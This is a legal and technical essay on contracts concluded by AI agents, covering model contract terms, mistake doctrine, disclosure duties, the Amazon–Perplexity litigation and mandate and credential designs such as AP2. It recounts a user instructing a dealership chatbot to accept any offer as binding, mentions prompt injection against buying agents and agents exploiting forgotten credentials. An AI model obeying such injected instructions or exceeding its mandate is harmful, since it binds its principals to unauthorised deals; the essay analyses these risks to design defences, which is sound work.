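Two companies that deal with each other regularly can agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing contract terms that companies can copy into a framework agreement or that a platform can put in its rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains a draft dated 28 May 2026, which the institute has not yet adopted.

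The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

- **Definition A:** the action falls outside the parameters or purposes set out in the contract.
- **Definition B:** it was not reasonable for the parties to expect the action, given the kind of system and what the contract allows it to do.
- **Definition C:** the action deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set for the system in accordance with the contract.

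Suppose the retailer's framework agreement caps hosting at $5,000 a month, and the retailer limits its agent to $4,500. A $4,800 contract would be unexpected under definition C but not under definition A. Under definition B, the companies could have a long dispute over whether it was unexpected. Definition C works only if the user is technically able to set limits for the system.

The companies then choose what follows from an unexpected outcome. In every version, a party normally bears the legal effects of what its system does. The four options differ in how it can avoid them:

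| Option | When the user can avoid the action | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| A | The outcome is unexpected as the contract defines it | None |
| B | The user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party agrees to release it | Prompt notice, so that both can review the action |
| C | The outcome is unexpected as the contract defines it, though the user may choose to accept it | Prompt notice of either choice |
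| D | The outcome is unexpected as the contract defines it | Prompt notice, or the user remains bound |

Option B gives the user little more than a right to ask. Option A is the most generous to the user, but the supplier might start work without learning that the retailer considers itself free of the deal. Option C requires the user to send notice but sets no consequence for failing to. Option D sets one, so it is the safest of the four for a supplier that needs to know whether the deal still holds.

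Unlike Article 8, options A, C and D don't require the other party to have known that anything was wrong. Combined with definition C, they let the retailer cancel a contract because of a setting that the supplier may never have seen. Option C also lets the retailer keep unexpected contracts that turn out well. If hosting prices move quickly, the retailer could wait a few days to see which way they go, and only the word "promptly" prevents this. Companies that choose this combination would do well to replace that word with a number of hours.

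### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chris Bakke visited the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership with a chatbot based on ChatGPT. He told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. Then he asked to pay $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for more than $50,000. The chatbot agreed and called its answer a legally binding offer. The dealership didn't sell him the car, and he doesn't appear to have sued.

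If he had sued, he would almost certainly have lost, probably before the court reached the law of mistake. No reasonable person would have thought the dealership meant to sell a new car for $1. The dealership could also have argued that a chatbot for answering questions had no apparent authority to sell cars.

If there were a contract, the dealership's next defence would be mistake. The court wouldn't need the programmer test, because it could examine Bakke's own knowledge, and he had planned the result. Under Singapore law, Bakke could still argue that the dealership's only mistake was to assume that its chatbot would work. But the majority in *Quoine* relied on B2C2 having had no part in the breakdown, whereas Bakke caused this one. The error would also be immediately obvious to the reasonable observer in Lord Mance's test.

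US courts generally let a party cancel a contract over a one-sided mistake about a basic assumption if that party didn't bear the risk of the mistake. One of three things must also be true: the other party caused the mistake, the other party had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Bakke's purchase meets all three conditions.

Article 8 would also release the dealership if California had enacted it. The dealership might have expected visitors to try to trick the chatbot, but it hardly expected to sell a car for $1, and Bakke knew that. Section 10 would not help directly, because the dealership isn't an individual and Bakke made no error. The European rules on digital assistants would matter more if Bakke had used his own assistant. The draft model terms are for businesses that have agreed to them beforehand, and the dealership had no such agreement with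 Bakke.

### The same car at 12% below the floor

Now suppose the dealership has set up its chatbot to conclude sales. The car is advertised at $52,000, and the dealership has told the chatbot never to go below $50,000. An ordinary customer asks for a discount and mentions a rival dealer's price. After some haggling, the chatbot agrees to $44,000, 12% below the floor, and the customer pays a deposit.

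The customer has no reason to think the offer is a joke, because he sees a discount of about 15% from the advertised price, which a dealer might well give to clear old stock. He can't see the dealership's price floor. The chatbot has apparent authority because the dealership invited customers to buy from it.

The mistake rules now give the dealership no way out. Both versions of the Singapore doctrine fail because the customer neither knew nor had reason to know that the chatbot had broken an instruction. Lord Mance's test also fails, because a reasonable buyer who learned of the deal would see a good price and no sign of a breakdown. If the customer had used an AI agent, there would be nothing wrong under the programmer test with telling it to ask for a discount. Article 8 would not help because its second condition is not met, even if the dealership could show that it had no reason to expect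 the sale.

In US law the dealership could still argue that enforcement would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v RRL Corp* (2001), a newspaper's error led a California dealer to advertise a used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995, which was 32% too low. The state's Supreme Court found that there was a contract but let the dealer cancel it, although the buyer hadn't known about the error. A court is much less likely to find enforcement unconscionable over a 12% shortfall, and a judge may have less sympathy for a dealer that chose to let a chatbot haggle than for one whose advertisement was misprinted by a newspaper.

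The dealership could get out of the deal if the customer were a taxi company and the two had a framework agreement based on the draft terms. Under definition C, a price below the floor is unexpected whatever the buyer knew, as long as the agreement let the dealership set that floor. With option D, the dealership would have to tell the buyer promptly that the price was unexpected. The chat log might also help if it showed that the chatbot had told the customer it couldn't go below $50,000 and then accepted $44,000. The customer would then have had reason to suspect an error, and both Article 8 and the mistake rules might apply after all.

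These rules therefore help least with the errors a modern AI agent is most likely to make. A party can easily undo an absurd price because everyone can see that it is wrong, but a price 12% too low, or a renewal clause the retailer had forbidden, looks like an ordinary term.

### Strict attribution or relief

Under strict attribution, a firm would have to honour whatever its system agreed to. This puts the risk on the party best able to reduce it, since the dealership can test its chatbot and limit what it may accept, while the customer can do neither. It also stops firms from blaming the AI whenever a deal turns out badly. That excuse is hard to disprove with a language model, because the model may give a different answer when someone repeats the conversation. Cancelling a deal may also disrupt other people's deals that depend on it, as the resale of B2C2's bitcoin shows. The majority in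 *Quoine* thought that a court shouldn't give traders another chance to review their contracts when they had already given up that chance.

The case for relief is strongest when the other party knew about the error, because it then had no honest expectation for the law to protect. Strict attribution would reward people for finding and tricking weak chatbots. It would also treat a firm that uses software worse than one that employs people, since the law already forgives some human mistakes. Supporters of strict attribution point out that firms can write their own cancellation rules. Lord Mance replied that the same is true of most situations in which courts grant relief for mistake. Quoine had tried to write such a rule but failed to make it part of the contract.

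The two sides disagree about fewer cases than this suggests. Most people would refuse to enforce the one-dollar sale and would hold the dealership to the sale at $44,000. The hard cases are those like *Quoine*, where the error was glaring but no person noticed it until the contract existed. For language models, Lord Mance's approach seems better, because the majority's test depends on the intentions of the person who chose the price, and there may be no such person. His approach would need limits to keep it from becoming a general right to reconsider. The firm should have to object as soon as it discovers the error, and it should lose the right to get out of the deal once an innocent third party has relied on it.

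## What must the other side be told?

Many disputes over authority and mistake depend on what the counterparty knew, such as whether the supplier could see the retailer's instruction against automatic renewal. A firm can improve its legal position by telling the other side more about its AI agent, but it may get a worse bargain as a result.

In the hosting example, the retailer could tell the supplier four things: that its purchasing agent is software, that the agent acts for the retailer, that the agent is not authorized to accept automatic renewal, and that it has misread renewal clauses before. The law treats each of these differently.

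| What is disclosed | To a consumer | Between businesses |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI system | A duty in the EU and, on varying conditions, in some US states | A duty in the EU if the AI deals directly with a person; otherwise mostly just advisable |
| For whom it acts | A duty for traders selling at a distance in the EU | Usually no duty, but a false denial can undo the contract |
| What it may agree to | No general duty | No general duty, but advisable |
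| How it works or has failed | Duties on particular subjects, such as personalised prices | Mostly whatever the contract requires, plus a duty to correct false statements |

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The broadest duty is in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. If an AI system is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The provider is the company that supplies the system under its own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that the duty also covers providers outside the EU if the system's output is used there. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

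The provider doesn't have to give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a guide by the law firm William Fry, describes this exception as narrow. A sales chatbot that calls itself Anna and writes fluent English would probably not qualify for it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several other duties. Generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate requirement to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension doesn't cover systems that interact with people.

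Article 50(1) protects people at work as well as consumers. If an employee of the retailer chats with the hosting company's sales agent, she is entitled to know that the agent is software. The duty does not cover two programs negotiating with each other, because it applies only to direct interaction with a human being.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would narrow that gap. Conventus Law reports that under the draft, a provider that can't reliably tell whether its agent will meet a person must make the agent disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. The provider of a sales agent in an open chat window can't tell who will be typing, so the agent would have to make this disclosure even to the retailer's software. The European Commission (2026) issued its final guidelines on 20 July, but courts don't have to follow either version.

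US states impose narrower duties. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage a purchase or sale. A company that only stays silent might not violate this law, and one that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law can protect companies too, because it defines "person" to include corporations. But it applies only to public-facing websites and apps, so it probably doesn't cover a private purchasing system.

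In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the consumer clearly asks. Since September 2025, Maine has required clear notice whenever a reasonable consumer might otherwise think a chatbot is human. Neither rule applies when businesses deal with each other.

UNCITRAL considered including a disclosure duty in its Model Law but decided against it, partly because the duty would have subjected contracts made by software to different rules from contracts made by people. Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties that exist under other law, such as consumer, data-protection or AI law. The guide to the Model Law lists information that such duties might cover, including who deployed a system, its operation logs and any malfunctions. According to the guide, a firm may be unable to get some of this information from the vendor that runs its software.

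The parties can also write their own disclosure rules, as algorithmic trading platforms already do. When two companies' programs negotiate with each other, a duty to disclose is therefore most likely to come from a framework agreement.

### The principal, the limits and the software's faults

US agency law usually allows a representative to make a contract without revealing that she acts for someone else (the principal). But the counterparty may be able to cancel if the representative falsely denied having a principal and she or the principal knew the counterparty would have refused to deal with that principal. For example, a hosting company might refuse to serve a direct competitor, which then sends an intermediary to buy the servers.

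Keeping the principal secret is harder to justify when the intermediary is software. A human representative who hides her principal is normally bound by the contract herself, so the counterparty has someone to sue. An AI agent can't be bound, so the counterparty may have to find out who was using the agent before making a claim.

EU law requires a business selling to consumers at a distance to identify itself and give information such as the total price before the sale. Härting, a German law firm, says these duties still apply when the buyer uses an AI agent. It is less clear how a shop should inform a customer whose software reads the page for her.

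Under the European Law Institute's 2025 model rules on consumers' digital assistants, traders should be told when a consumer is using an assistant. Traders should not then shut assistants out by putting up unjustified barriers to their use. Consumers should be told about the assistant supplier's conflicts of interest, such as payments from the shops it recommends. The rules are proposals, so neither traders nor suppliers have to follow them yet.

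No general rule requires a firm to disclose what its agent may agree to. But a firm usually can't rely later on a limit it kept secret, so it has a good reason to disclose it. Whether a supplier can verify an agent's stated limits is a separate, technical problem.

Duties to explain how a system works mostly apply only to particular subjects. EU traders must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York has had a similar rule since November 2025 for prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data. A dealership there might have to give this notice if its chatbot used a customer's browsing history to set the size of a discount.

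### Bluffs and false statements

Whatever a firm chooses to disclose, its agent must not make false statements of fact. In US contract law, a party can usually cancel a contract if it justifiably relied on a false statement that was material, meaning likely to influence a reasonable person. This applies even if the speaker did not know the statement was false.

This makes the rule easy to apply to AI systems, because the court doesn't have to decide what the software knew. Suppose the hosting company's agent says the servers are in Germany when they are in Ireland, and the retailer needs German storage. The retailer could probably cancel even if nobody at the hosting company knew what the agent had said.

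Damages usually require some fault. For fraud, the retailer would have to show that someone at the hosting company knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, for example because an employee had told the agent to say whatever closed the deal. In Canada, Moffatt won by showing that Air Canada had been careless.

English law can make the claim easier. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement led to a contract owes damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. That would be hard to prove if no employee knew about the statement. The company might argue that it reasonably believed its agent was generally accurate, but a court might not accept that as a belief about where the servers were.

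In both US and English law, a firm can also be liable for misrepresentation if it finds an error and stays silent. If the hosting company's staff read the log and see the statement about Germany before the retailer accepts, they must correct it.

Bluffing about a reservation price is different, because negotiators expect it. The American Bar Association's ethics rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but under the official comment, statements about what a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. In a 2006 opinion, the association gave the example of a client whose board has authorised a settlement above $50. The lawyer may say that the client doesn't wish to pay more than $50, but not that the board has formally rejected any higher figure.

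These rules bind only lawyers, but the same distinction works for AI agents. Suppose the retailer's agent may spend up to $5,000 a month and has no other offers:

- "We don't want to pay more than $3,800" is an ordinary bluff.
- "My settings block any payment above $3,800" is a false statement about the agent's authority.
- "Another supplier has offered us $3,500" is a false statement about the market.

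Courts have treated the third kind as misrepresentation for decades. In *Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm Building Corp* (1952), a Massachusetts landlord got a tenant to agree to a much higher rent by inventing a rival offer. The state's highest court held that the tenant could sue, because the existence of a rival offer was a matter of fact.

The first two statements may be harder to tell apart when they come from software. An experienced seller is skeptical when a human buyer says "$3,800 is my maximum", but may take the same message from a program as a report of its settings. A firm that wants to allow bluffing should therefore limit its agent to statements about what the firm wants and never let it describe how it was configured.

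The agent's instructions should also give it an honest way to refuse. An agent told only to hide its spending limit may invent a reason for turning down an offer. It could instead say that it won't discuss its budget.

### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

The main court case about AI agents that don't identify themselves is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

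A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court overturned it on 4 August. The federal law at issue punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the shopper was the person accessing Amazon. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

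The ruling depended on how Comet works. Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that the assistant sends screenshots from the shopper's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its vendor's servers and connects to the shop directly.

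The judges said that they were not creating a legal regime for shopping agents, and that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. They did not decide that such agents may hide what they are. This might leave shoppers exposed to legal claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks in a comment whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

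Amazon has since relied more on its terms. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and argued that such applications should "operate openly" (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

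*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a federal judge had cut parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. No court in the case has yet decided whether a shopping agent has a general duty to identify itself.

Amazon has reasons beyond security for wanting to know when an agent is using its site. Its complaint against Perplexity cites security risks, and Amazon says Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. If Comet had identified itself,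 Amazon would have blocked it. A duty to identify agents would therefore give large shops more power over which agents their customers can use, unless the law also limited the shops' right to refuse agents.

### What disclosure does to sales and bargaining

The best-known experiment on AI disclosure and sales, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), is now mostly of historical interest. Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut its purchase rate by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

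Few customers in 2019 had had a useful conversation with a machine, and the calls followed a tight script. Customers today may react less strongly.

Older laboratory games show that disclosure can help or hurt the side using the machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had about 700 people play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. A program got more cooperation than human players did when its partners thought it was human, but lost that advantage when they knew it was a program. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people respond to proposals for splitting $10, where a refusal left both sides with nothing. Participants rejected unfair splits less often when the proposals came from a computer. People might therefore show less goodwill toward a disclosed AI negotiator but also be less angry at a low offer.

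In a more recent experiment, 3,552 people played games of bargaining, trust and cooperation for money, and ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of other participants (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). People who knew they faced ChatGPT were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative, even though a real person stood to gain or lose. The effect disappeared when they knew only that their counterpart might be ChatGPT.

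That last result suggests that a general notice such as "some of our negotiators are AI systems" would disadvantage a firm less than a notice in each conversation. But it would give the other side less information and would probably not satisfy Article 50(1), which requires that people know they are interacting with AI.

Disclosure seems to matter less when people judge an argument than when they divide money. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling the messages as AI-written did not significantly change this effect, although about 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

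None of these experiments had people negotiate a contract with a 2026 model, so we can't tell from them how much disclosure would hurt the hosting company. But in Walmart's pilot, most of the suppliers reached agreement knowing they were dealing with a chatbot, so disclosure needn't ruin a business negotiation.

### How much to reveal

The case for secrecy is that the other side can choose its tricks better if it knows it is dealing with software. A dishonest supplier may well try a prompt injection on a buyer that discloses it is software, but would have no reason to send one to a human. It might also raise its opening price, because some AI agents take the first acceptable offer. And if people treat disclosed AI systems less fairly, an honest firm loses money compared with a competitor that hides its software.

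Hiding that a buyer is software gives little protection against prompt injection, though. An attacker can send the same hidden instruction to every buyer with almost no effort and see which ones follow it. A reply within a second at three in the morning also reveals that the buyer is software. A firm that relies on this secrecy would do better to fix the vulnerability.

The other side has good reasons to want to know when it is dealing with software. A salesperson who knows can check a strange offer with a human before relying on it. She can also decide not to spend an afternoon haggling with a program that does not tire.

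Disclosure can also help the firm that makes it. If the hosting company's agent offers a year of servers for $40 a month, and the company has disclosed that the agent is an AI system, the buyer will find it harder to claim it had no reason to suspect an error. That could help the company under Article 8 of the Model Law or the ordinary rules on mistake.

On balance, a firm should disclose that its agent is software and whom it acts for, even where no law requires it. The experiments suggest that disclosure may put the firm at a disadvantage, especially when dealing with people. But a counterparty that finds out later is likely to trust the firm less, and a firm whose agent has denied being AI may face a misrepresentation claim.

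Price limits are the exception, because a seller that learns the budget may raise its price towards it, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The retailer can avoid this by disclosing only limits that don't reveal what it would pay, such as the ban on automatic renewal or a maximum contract length. If it also wants protection against a very large unauthorised purchase, it could announce that any contract above $10,000 a month needs a manager's approval, while keeping its agent's private limit at $5,000. The supplier would then know when to ask for a manager's approval without learning how much the retailer would pay for hosting. The retailer would still bear the risk that its agent agrees to a price between the two figures.

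People may also want to know about the AI system on their own side. Participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model represented them, and rules on disclosure to counterparties don't address this problem.

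## How can an AI system's authority be limited and proved?

The hosting company could limit its sales agent by writing "never sell below $3,600 a month" in the prompt. A recent model will usually follow this instruction, and most models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment rarely broke their price limits. But the model processes the instruction as text, alongside everything the customer writes. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, conclude that instructions in ordinary language aren't reliable enough to be the only limit. A model may misread an ambiguous instruction, two instructions may conflict, and a prompt injection may override them all. A model given its price limit can also reveal it, as some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did.

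### Separating proposals from commitments

A stronger design gives the bargaining to one program and the power to bind the company to another. It works in four steps:

1. The AI model negotiates with the customer and enters the proposed terms in a standard form.
2. A separate program compares the form with a mandate, a recorded, checkable statement of what the agent may agree to on the company's behalf.
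3. If every term complies, the program signs the contract or releases the payment. The model has no key, password or card number that would let it do so itself.
4. The program logs the proposal, the version of the mandate it used and the result, including any rejection.

The checking program should be deterministic. It doesn't read the conversation, so a customer can't talk it into an exception. If someone tricks the model, the worst result should be a bad contract that still complies with the mandate. The log helps in a later dispute, and the Future of Privacy Forum suggests such records could show that a user authorised the agent.

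Limiting and proving an AI system's authority depends on keeping its credentials away from the model. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that stores the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. A tricked agent could still ask the vault to use them, so something has to check each request against the mandate.

*Back to the Future*, by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords or long-lived access keys. These often end up unprotected in settings files and logs. Even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The hosting company would gain little from a checking program if its agent could still open a salesperson's e-signature account.

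Contracts are harder to control than payments because the agent's messages can form a contract even if the checking program signed nothing. The company could have the program check every outgoing message, but simple code can't reliably tell an acceptance from small talk. It would be safer for both companies to agree beforehand that only a signed document binds them.

### A sample mandate

Suppose the hosting company's sales director approves the mandate below, and the agent then submits two proposals on 2 February 2027. The liability cap is the most the company would have to pay the customer if something went wrong.

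| Term | Mandate | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | At least $3,600 | $3,800 | $3,950 |
| Contract length | 6 to 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Liability cap | No more than 12 months' fees | $45,600 | $250,000 |
| Barred clauses | Exclusivity; a promise to match the lowest price any customer pays | None | Lowest-price promise |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | In time | In time |
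| Revocation | The sales director may withdraw the mandate at any time | Not withdrawn | Not withdrawn |
| **Result** | | **Signed** | **Rejected** |

The program rejects the second proposal however good the price is. A serious failure could cost the company $250,000, and the lowest-price promise could force the company to cut this customer's price whenever it gave another customer a discount. A revenue-maximising model would probably choose this proposal, because it would bring in $94,800, more than twice as much as the first.

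The numbers in a contract are easy to check, but barred clauses are harder to catch because a customer can word a lowest-price promise in many ways. The company could require the agent to build every contract from approved clauses with blanks for the numbers, and send anything else to an employee. A second AI model could search free text for barred clauses, but it might misread them or be tricked too, so letting it block contracts is safer than letting it approve them.

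Approved clauses rule out some trades that would benefit both sides. The agents in AgenticPay already missed much of the value available in terms other than price. A company that uses approved clauses should therefore include the trades its customers are most likely to want, such as a lower price for a longer contract.

Somebody also has to turn the sales director's wishes into rules that a program can apply. South and colleagues suggest that she write them in plain English, have a language model translate them, and then check the translation. They acknowledge that she may miss a subtle error and that an attacker could target the translation. The design is reasonable, but they left testing the translation's accuracy to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well their proposal works.

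The program must check for revocation just before signing, since a mandate that was valid when the negotiation began may have been withdrawn by the end. Revocation doesn't undo contracts the program has already signed. As with the dismissed purchasing manager, a customer who hasn't heard about the revocation may still be able to rely on the program's apparent authority.

Several negotiations may also draw on the same limit at once. If the company has room for one more customer, two copies of its agent could each check the limit, find room and sign. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking the authority of people and software. The protocol prevents this conflict by reserving the capacity before it issues a single-use credential. It applies the same method to limits on single transactions and on their total.

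### Credentials that the other side can check

The checking program protects the company that runs it, but the retailer may still want to know whether the sales agent really acts for the hosting company. South and colleagues propose giving the agent digitally signed records, called tokens, that the retailer's software can verify. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people log in to one service through another and give an app limited access to their data.

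There are three tokens:

- **User ID token:** identifies the person who is delegating.
- **Agent ID token:** identifies the software and may describe its abilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token:** links the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when its authority ends and where to check for revocation. The person signs this token.

A delegation token is signed, so if anyone changes its maximum contract length from 24 months to 36, the signature no longer matches. Delegation tokens also avoid making the agent's actions look like the user's own, as shared passwords do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this problem impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent.

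South and colleagues argue that verifiable authority would reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. The retailer would have better evidence of authority than an account name or past orders. But it could no longer rely on apparent authority for a contract longer than the 24 months stated in the token.

A valid delegation token doesn't prove that the person who signed it could bind the company. A junior employee could delegate authority to sign a million-dollar contract that she has no power to sign herself. *Provable Authority* proposes to solve this problem by checking the agent's authority against the same record that the company uses for its employees.

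Long chains of delegation are also hard to verify. If the hosting company's agent asks another firm's agent to negotiate for it, the retailer might be able to verify the agent it is talking to but not trace that agent's authority back to the hosting company. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time and delegates in a single step, and there is no standard format for recording a longer chain.

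### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats an AI shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires all verification to run in deterministic code.

In AP2, a Checkout Mandate sets what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate sets what it may pay. If the user is present, she approves the final order, and if not, she signs "open" mandates in advance that state her conditions. When the agent finds an order that meets these conditions, the shop signs the order and the agent signs "closed" mandates for it. Each closed mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the order that changes if anyone alters the order. The shop checks the items, the payment companies check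 the amount, and both send back receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent's order for $199 passes. It would fail if the price were $201, the shop were different, or the order included a second pair.

The signatures and receipts are good evidence that the purchase met the conditions. They are weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because the shopping agent drafts the mandates she signs. AP2 requires a screen that doesn't rely on AI to show her the terms and get her consent, but this helps only if she reads them. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign instead of the user, in which case the shop has to rely on the provider's assurance that she agreed.

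Confusing dollars with cents in a mandate could make the payment limit a hundred times too high or too low. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars.

AP2 forbids the shopping agent from reusing an open mandate unless its previous attempt was rejected. Without this rule, a user who wanted one pair of sneakers might pay for several. But the rule depends partly on the agent, which AP2 treats as untrusted. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a technical way to enforce single use.

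A valid signature doesn't show that the bargain is wise. The same sneakers might cost $120 elsewhere. If an approved shop used prompt injection to win the order, as dishonest businesses did in *Magentic Marketplace*, the mandates would still be valid. Likewise, a customer who tricked the hosting company's agent could get a properly signed contract at $3,600 a month. The mandate wouldn't detect the manipulation, but it would limit the harm. Compared with the $4,000 asking price, the company would lose at most $9,600 over the longest contract the mandate allows.

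AP2 would need additions to handle the hosting contract. Its standard conditions cover things like shops, items, amounts and dates, but not liability caps or barred clauses. Developers can define new conditions if they specify exactly how to check them. The current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

### Identifying the agent

A shop may also want to know whose software is placing the order. Eco, a vendor, points out in its guide to AP2 that the protocol doesn't establish who the agent is. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent by adding a signed identity to its web requests. A valid identity helps a shop tell a known shopping agent from an impostor, but it doesn't prove that the user authorised a particular purchase, so the two protocols work best together.

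According to PayPal's description of an earlier version of AP2, the Payment Mandate lets banks and card networks see that an agent was involved in a purchase and whether the user was present. They could use this to look more closely at purchases made when the user was absent.

NIST is still working out what guidance to give businesses. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still invites comments ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

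The project would help the hosting company manage its own agent more than it would help the retailer verify that agent, because Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside an organisation. Their initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though they may cover public-facing agents later.

### Agreeing on systems and settings

Companies that trade regularly can also limit their agents through a framework agreement. The draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner let companies define eligible automated systems by listing particular systems, setting technical specifications, setting functional requirements, or allowing any system suitable for forming or performing a contract.

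A list of approved models is the easiest to check, but it may go out of date whenever a vendor replaces a model. A functional requirement lasts longer. For example, the companies could require a separate program to check each contract against a current mandate before any system can sign it. But the other side can't easily verify this from outside, so it might ask for test results or a right to inspect.

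Under another draft term, each company must make its system's settings match those in the agreement and warrant that it has done so. If the agreement sets a maximum contract length of 24 months and the hosting company's system allows 36, that company is in breach even if its agent never signs a contract longer than 24 months.

It is less clear whether a company may privately set a stricter limit. If the agreement allows the retailer's agent to spend up to $5,000 a month but the retailer sets the limit at $4,500, the hosting company could argue that the settings don't match the agreement. The companies can avoid this dispute by stating that the agreed figures are outer limits and that either side may set stricter ones.

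The draft gives three alternatives for what happens if a company uses an ineligible system:

- **Option A:** The agreement doesn't cover the system's actions, so the ordinary law decides their effect.
- **Option B:** The company is in breach of contract, and the other side has the usual remedies.
- **Option C:** The company bears the legal effects of the system's actions and must compensate the other side for any resulting losses. The parties can also bar it from relying on the rules for unexpected outcomes.

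Suppose the retailer replaces its listed purchasing agent with an unlisted one, which agrees to a two-year renewal. Under Option A, the general law on attribution and mistake would apply. Under Option B, the hosting company would have a claim, but perhaps no loss to recover if it is happy with the renewal. Under Option C, the renewal would normally bind the retailer, and with the additional bar, the retailer couldn't escape it by calling it unexpected.

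Option C gives companies the strongest reason to check which software they are using. It could be harsh on the retailer if a vendor changed the model without telling it, so companies that choose this option should agree on how to approve updates and replacements.

### Keeping the price limit secret

If the hosting company publishes its whole mandate, customers will see the $3,600 floor. If it publishes only the limits that don't reveal the floor, customers can't verify the agent's authority over the price.

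AP2 shows different limits to different parties. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, which lists the permitted items and shops, and the payment companies receive the Payment Mandate, which contains the user's spending limit. The payment companies can confirm that a $199 purchase is within the limit without telling the shop what the limit is. This protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments, which AP2 allows, because the same business may then receive both mandates.

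When no suitable third party exists, a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge range proof could show that a price is within a limit without revealing the limit. AP2's credentials, by contrast, can only hide or reveal a piece of information. Using a range proof would add complexity, and it would prove only that the agent had authority to accept the price.

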